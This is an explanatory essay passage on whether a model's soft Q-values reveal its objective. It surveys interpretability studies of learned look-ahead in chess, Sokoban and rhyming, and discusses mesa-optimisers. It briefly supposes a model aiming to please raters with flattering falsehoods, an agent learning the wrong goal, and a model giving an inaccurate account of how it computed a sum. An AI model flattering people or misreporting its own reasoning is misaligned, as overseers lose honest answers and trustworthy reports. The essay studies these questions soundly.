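If the training record is complete, training converged, and the log-ratio matches the training reward exactly, we have excellent evidence about what the developers trained the model to do. This evidence doesn't establish whether the model pursues that objective.

The two-letter generator could be a table of stored probabilities, like the word-pair table. Developers could adjust it using the training reward until it produced the probabilities above, and the log-ratios would then recover the reward exactly. If they later changed the reward for BB to 5, the table would still produce BB 1.7% of the time until they trained it again.

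Several objectives can also agree on every training prompt. Suppose developers reward an assistant for high ratings, and raters prefer the truthful answer on every training prompt. A model that aims to please the rater and a model that aims to be truthful can then reach the same probabilities on those prompts, and therefore the same log-ratios. We can know from the training record that ratings were the reward and still not know which of the two models we have. To distinguish them, we would need a prompt on which raters prefer a flattering falsehood, and training has not fixed what either model does there.

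Knowing the training reward can still change the odds that a model pursues a particular goal. Suppose we have good reason to think that 20% of models trained to convergence on a certain reward come to pursue it, and that the rest acquire habits that happen to earn it. If we learn from the training record that a model belongs to this group, the probability that it pursues the reward is 20%. Computing its log-ratio on the training prompts doesn't change that probability, because at convergence both kinds of model have the same log-ratio on those prompts.

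## Whether the soft Q reading can tell learned search from learned habit

Two models with the same log-ratios may still arrive at their choices in different ways. For instance, three generators of two-letter strings can all have the soft-optimal policy from the first example, which begins with B 61% of the time and follows a B with an A 88% of the time.

- The *table* stores two logits for each of the three states and looks them up.
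- The *imitator* is a small neural network that someone trained on the table's strings until its probabilities matched.
- The *planner* stores six rewards and no logits. Before each letter, it works back from the ends of the strings, computes the soft values and applies the softmax.

The planner's logits for the first letter are 1.69 for A and 2.13 for B. The table could contain copies of these numbers, and the imitator could produce them too, since its training doesn't fix the offset of its logits. All three systems can therefore have identical logits in every state, and reading the logits as soft Q-values then gives the same reward for each. This reading is correct for all three, but the planner is the only one we know gets its numbers by working out consequences. MEG also depends only on the policy, so it gives the three systems equal scores. The log-probability reward fits even the planner,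 although an agent can maximise that reward without looking ahead.

We can tell the planner from the table by editing them. If we change the planner's stored reward for writing A after a B from 2 to 0, the soft value of "B" drops from 2.13 to 0.69, and the planner begins with B only 27% of the time. If we change the table's logit for A after a B from 2 to 0, the table writes A after a B half the time. But it still begins with B 61% of the time, because none of its entries depends on another. The effect of an edit on the imitator depends on what it learned, which we can't work out from its logits.

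### Optimisers and amortised policies

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The planner fits this definition, but the table doesn't. When training produces a network that is an optimiser, the paper calls the network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective a *mesa-objective*.

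"Risks from Learned Optimization" stresses that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the search for a good way to do that. Similarly, if somebody used the planner to fill in the table, the search was over before the table produced its first string.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioural objective*, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has one, though they call it neither interesting nor useful to know. It is much like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. The log-probability reward is the same kind of behavioural objective, and it exists whether or not the system has a mesa-objective.

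Training a network to output real Q-values wouldn't show whether it had learned to search, either. They give the example of TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search into the calculation of its Q-values, and suggest that an ordinary Q-learning network could learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in. But the ordinary network could also learn to map states to the same values without search, so its outputs wouldn't show which it had learned.

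Beren Millidge makes a closely related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A *direct* optimiser works out a solution for each problem it is given, as a chess program does when it builds a new tree of possible moves for each position. An *amortised* optimiser learns a mapping from problems to solutions in advance and then applies it. Collecting the solutions and training on them takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over many uses because each later answer takes little. Almost all of modern machine learning is amortised in this sense, including next-token prediction. Many game-playing systems are hybrids, in which a learned policy suggests promising moves and a search examines them.

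Millidge restates the question about mesa-optimisers as whether amortised training can produce a direct optimiser inside the network. For some problems, the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem. Millidge thinks, though is fairly unsure, that this is hard for current networks, because each token gets a fixed number of layers and tree search needs repeated steps and branching. A fixed number of layers limits the depth of a search but still allows shallow ones, such as the planner's, which needs only two rounds of calculation. A language model can also write down intermediate steps and read them back, so a search could run across many tokens even if no single pass through the network contains one.

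### Three claims about a network

Saying that a language model's logits are Q-values can suggest any of three things:

1. We can write the outputs as soft Q-values.
2. The network represents something about the future internally, such as the value of a state or a later action.
3. The network uses that representation to choose what to do now.

Cao and colleagues proved that we can write the outputs as soft Q-values, so no experiment bears on whether we can. To find out whether a network represents the future, researchers usually train a *probe*. This is a simple classifier that predicts, say, a later move from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. The probe may be learning to predict the move by itself, so researchers also train baseline probes on the raw input or on a copy of the network with random weights.

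A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. Suppose one unit in the imitator always holds the soft value of the current state, but the weights leading out of that unit are all zero. A probe could read the value perfectly, even though the unit would have no effect on any letter. To test whether the network uses an activation, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. They can replace it with the activation from a run on a different input, which is called *activation patching*, or add a vector to it, which is called *steering*.

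An edit supports the claim that a network uses a representation of the future only if it changes a representation of something later and thereby changes an earlier choice, as editing the reward for the second letter changed the planner's first letter. Editing the logit for the choice itself is not enough, because adding 1 to the logit for "dog" multiplies the odds of "dog" by 2.72 in any softmax model, including the word-pair table.

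### Look-ahead in a chess network

The policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a good test case because it is an amortised copy of a search, trained to predict which moves a tree search had explored most. It normally guides another tree search, but it also plays well alone, choosing a move in a single pass. Its policy is a softmax over the legal moves, so its logits are soft Q-values for some reward.

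Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network without the external search. They took about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version failed, because those were the most likely to need look-ahead. In each puzzle, the network makes a move, the opponent replies, and the network makes the third move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for signs of the third move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

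A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. Another experiment patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive other square gave an average drop of only 0.55.

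They also found a component that seemed to carry information from the third move back to the first. It contains 4,096 attention weights, which control how much each square draws on every other. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single one of these weights to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

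This is good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, which they say one might call search, and they selected positions in which look-ahead was likely. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the same kind of network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves.

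But look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same network would output at each layer if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move appeared at an intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the tests for look-ahead. The results were similar to those on solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller, and probes could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

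The network usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved without steering.

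These puzzles are awkward for anyone who takes the logits to be the network's own estimates of value. The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output gives the position after the correct move a better chance than the position after the move the network prefers. The logits rank the two moves the other way round. The theorem still provides a reward for which the network's choice is soft-optimal, but the reward can't simply be the network's own estimate of its winning chances. (The estimates come from separate passes on the two later positions, so the network may not have had both available when it chose.)

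### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no simulator for trying out moves. But its recurrent network repeats its calculation three times before each move, which removes part of Millidge's reason for doubting that a network could search.

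Bush and colleagues say an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained small probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these far better from the agent's activations than from the raw picture of the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

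These routes changed as the agent computed. In some levels, the probes first showed a short route that was blocked and then a longer one that worked. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation. Extra time, which would not help a lookup table, began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point in training when the probes began to work well.

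To test whether the agent used the plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the plan avoid the short route and start on the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
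|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors used as a control sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time, and their results varied widely from one set to another. The probe vectors still worked much better in most cases, with the narrowest gap for boxes in the first layer.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Most of it is examples of the agent replacing a bad plan with a better one, and a process that repairs broken routes without scoring them might look similar. The probes also decode future actions, not the values of states. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in general.

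### Rhymes chosen in advance

For language models, the best-known evidence comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ends in "grab it", and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". The model could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen the rhyme first.

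The researchers approximated parts of the model with 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit". In another experiment, suppressing both words' features and adding one for "green" changed the final word only when done at the line break. The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

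The features also changed the earlier words, so that the line led up to the new ending. This matters because, if they had changed only the last word, they could have just been storing which sound to use there.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or they missed some of its plans. They describe their case studies as a biased selection of successes and say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also don't show how the model chooses between two candidate rhymes, so the experiment is better evidence of planning ahead than of search.

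### What later studies of rhyme found

Other researchers have since run similar tests on open models, with mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on more than ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first word of the new line. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

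Probes find information about the rhyme at the line break in all three large models, but this doesn't show that all three plan their rhymes there. When Ma and Rui patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break did almost nothing, while patching the last word of the first line worked well in every layer. These two models seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word whenever they need it. The information at the line break may be there only because the network gathers information about earlier words at every token.

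Patching can still miss things. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to redirect the rhymes of Gemma 2 2B with six standard methods, including patching. All six failed, but steering with features like those Lindsey and colleagues used succeeded. In one poem, steering raised the probability of the word "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. So an intervention may have no effect because the researchers edited the wrong thing.

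Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the result for Claude. According to a July 2026 correction, the steering worked at the last token before the rhyme, but the same edit at the line break had no effect in the small models tested. A model that selects a rhyme just before writing it may not be planning the line.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test that would exclude such cases. A model plans only if some representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a feature for "accountant" should also make the model write "an" instead of "a" before that word. Some models pass this test in simple sentences. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* uses simpler steering methods that are easy to apply to many models, and reports that they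 can change rhymes in poems and answers to questions. The two results are compatible, because a model can have a likely rhyme available early without choosing the earlier words to lead to it.

Asking the model how it works would be easier but unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and finding its last digit along another. When they asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

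### Whether the mechanism matters

Even if careful experiments found no search in a language model, the model could still be goal-directed, because a learned mapping can also produce choices that change when their effects change. For example, if the model that has to call fetch_1 or fetch_2 to get a document was trained on thousands of tasks with differently described commands, it may have learned to call whichever command has a description that matches the task. It would then switch commands when an experimenter swapped the documents and updated the descriptions, without needing to search a tree of possible futures.

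Search, on the other hand, doesn't guarantee goal-directed behaviour. If the planner's list of rewards or its rule for appending letters is wrong, it will compute the wrong choice. In the forgotten chess puzzles, the look-ahead finds the winning move and later layers discard it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this.

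So to find out whether a system is goal-directed, it makes sense to first test its behaviour under changed conditions, for instance by swapping the destinations of two actions. We can also learn something about the mechanism from such tests. Suppose the rewards for the six two-letter strings appear in the prompt, and each can be 0, 1 or 2, which gives 729 possible sets of rewards. If we train a network on 600 of them and it also gives the soft-optimal probabilities for the other 129, it must have learned some way of getting from rewards to choices rather than just storing 600 answers.

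At that point, direct and amortised optimisation become hard to distinguish. For two-letter strings, the soft-optimal probabilities can be computed with a few exponentials, sums and logarithms. A network that has learned to perform these operations in successive layers does the same calculation as the planner, even though its developers trained it as an amortised policy.

Behavioural tests are also limited because nobody can run all of them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things. A maze with blue doors and red furniture would show which, but someone would have to think of trying it. For real systems, there are many such tests that no one has thought of, and some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to create. Finding the representation that the agent uses to pick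 its destination might reveal earlier that it had learned the wrong goal.

Knowing the mechanism also helps us predict how a system will behave far from its training. Millidge argues that a direct optimiser with enough computing time can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, whereas an amortised policy tends to stay near the behaviour it learned. We would expect this difference if we lengthened the strings from two letters to ten. The planner could use the same program to work through all 1,024 strings, given a reward for each letter in each state. A network that had learned a shortcut for two-letter strings might fail, even if it had passed every test on them.
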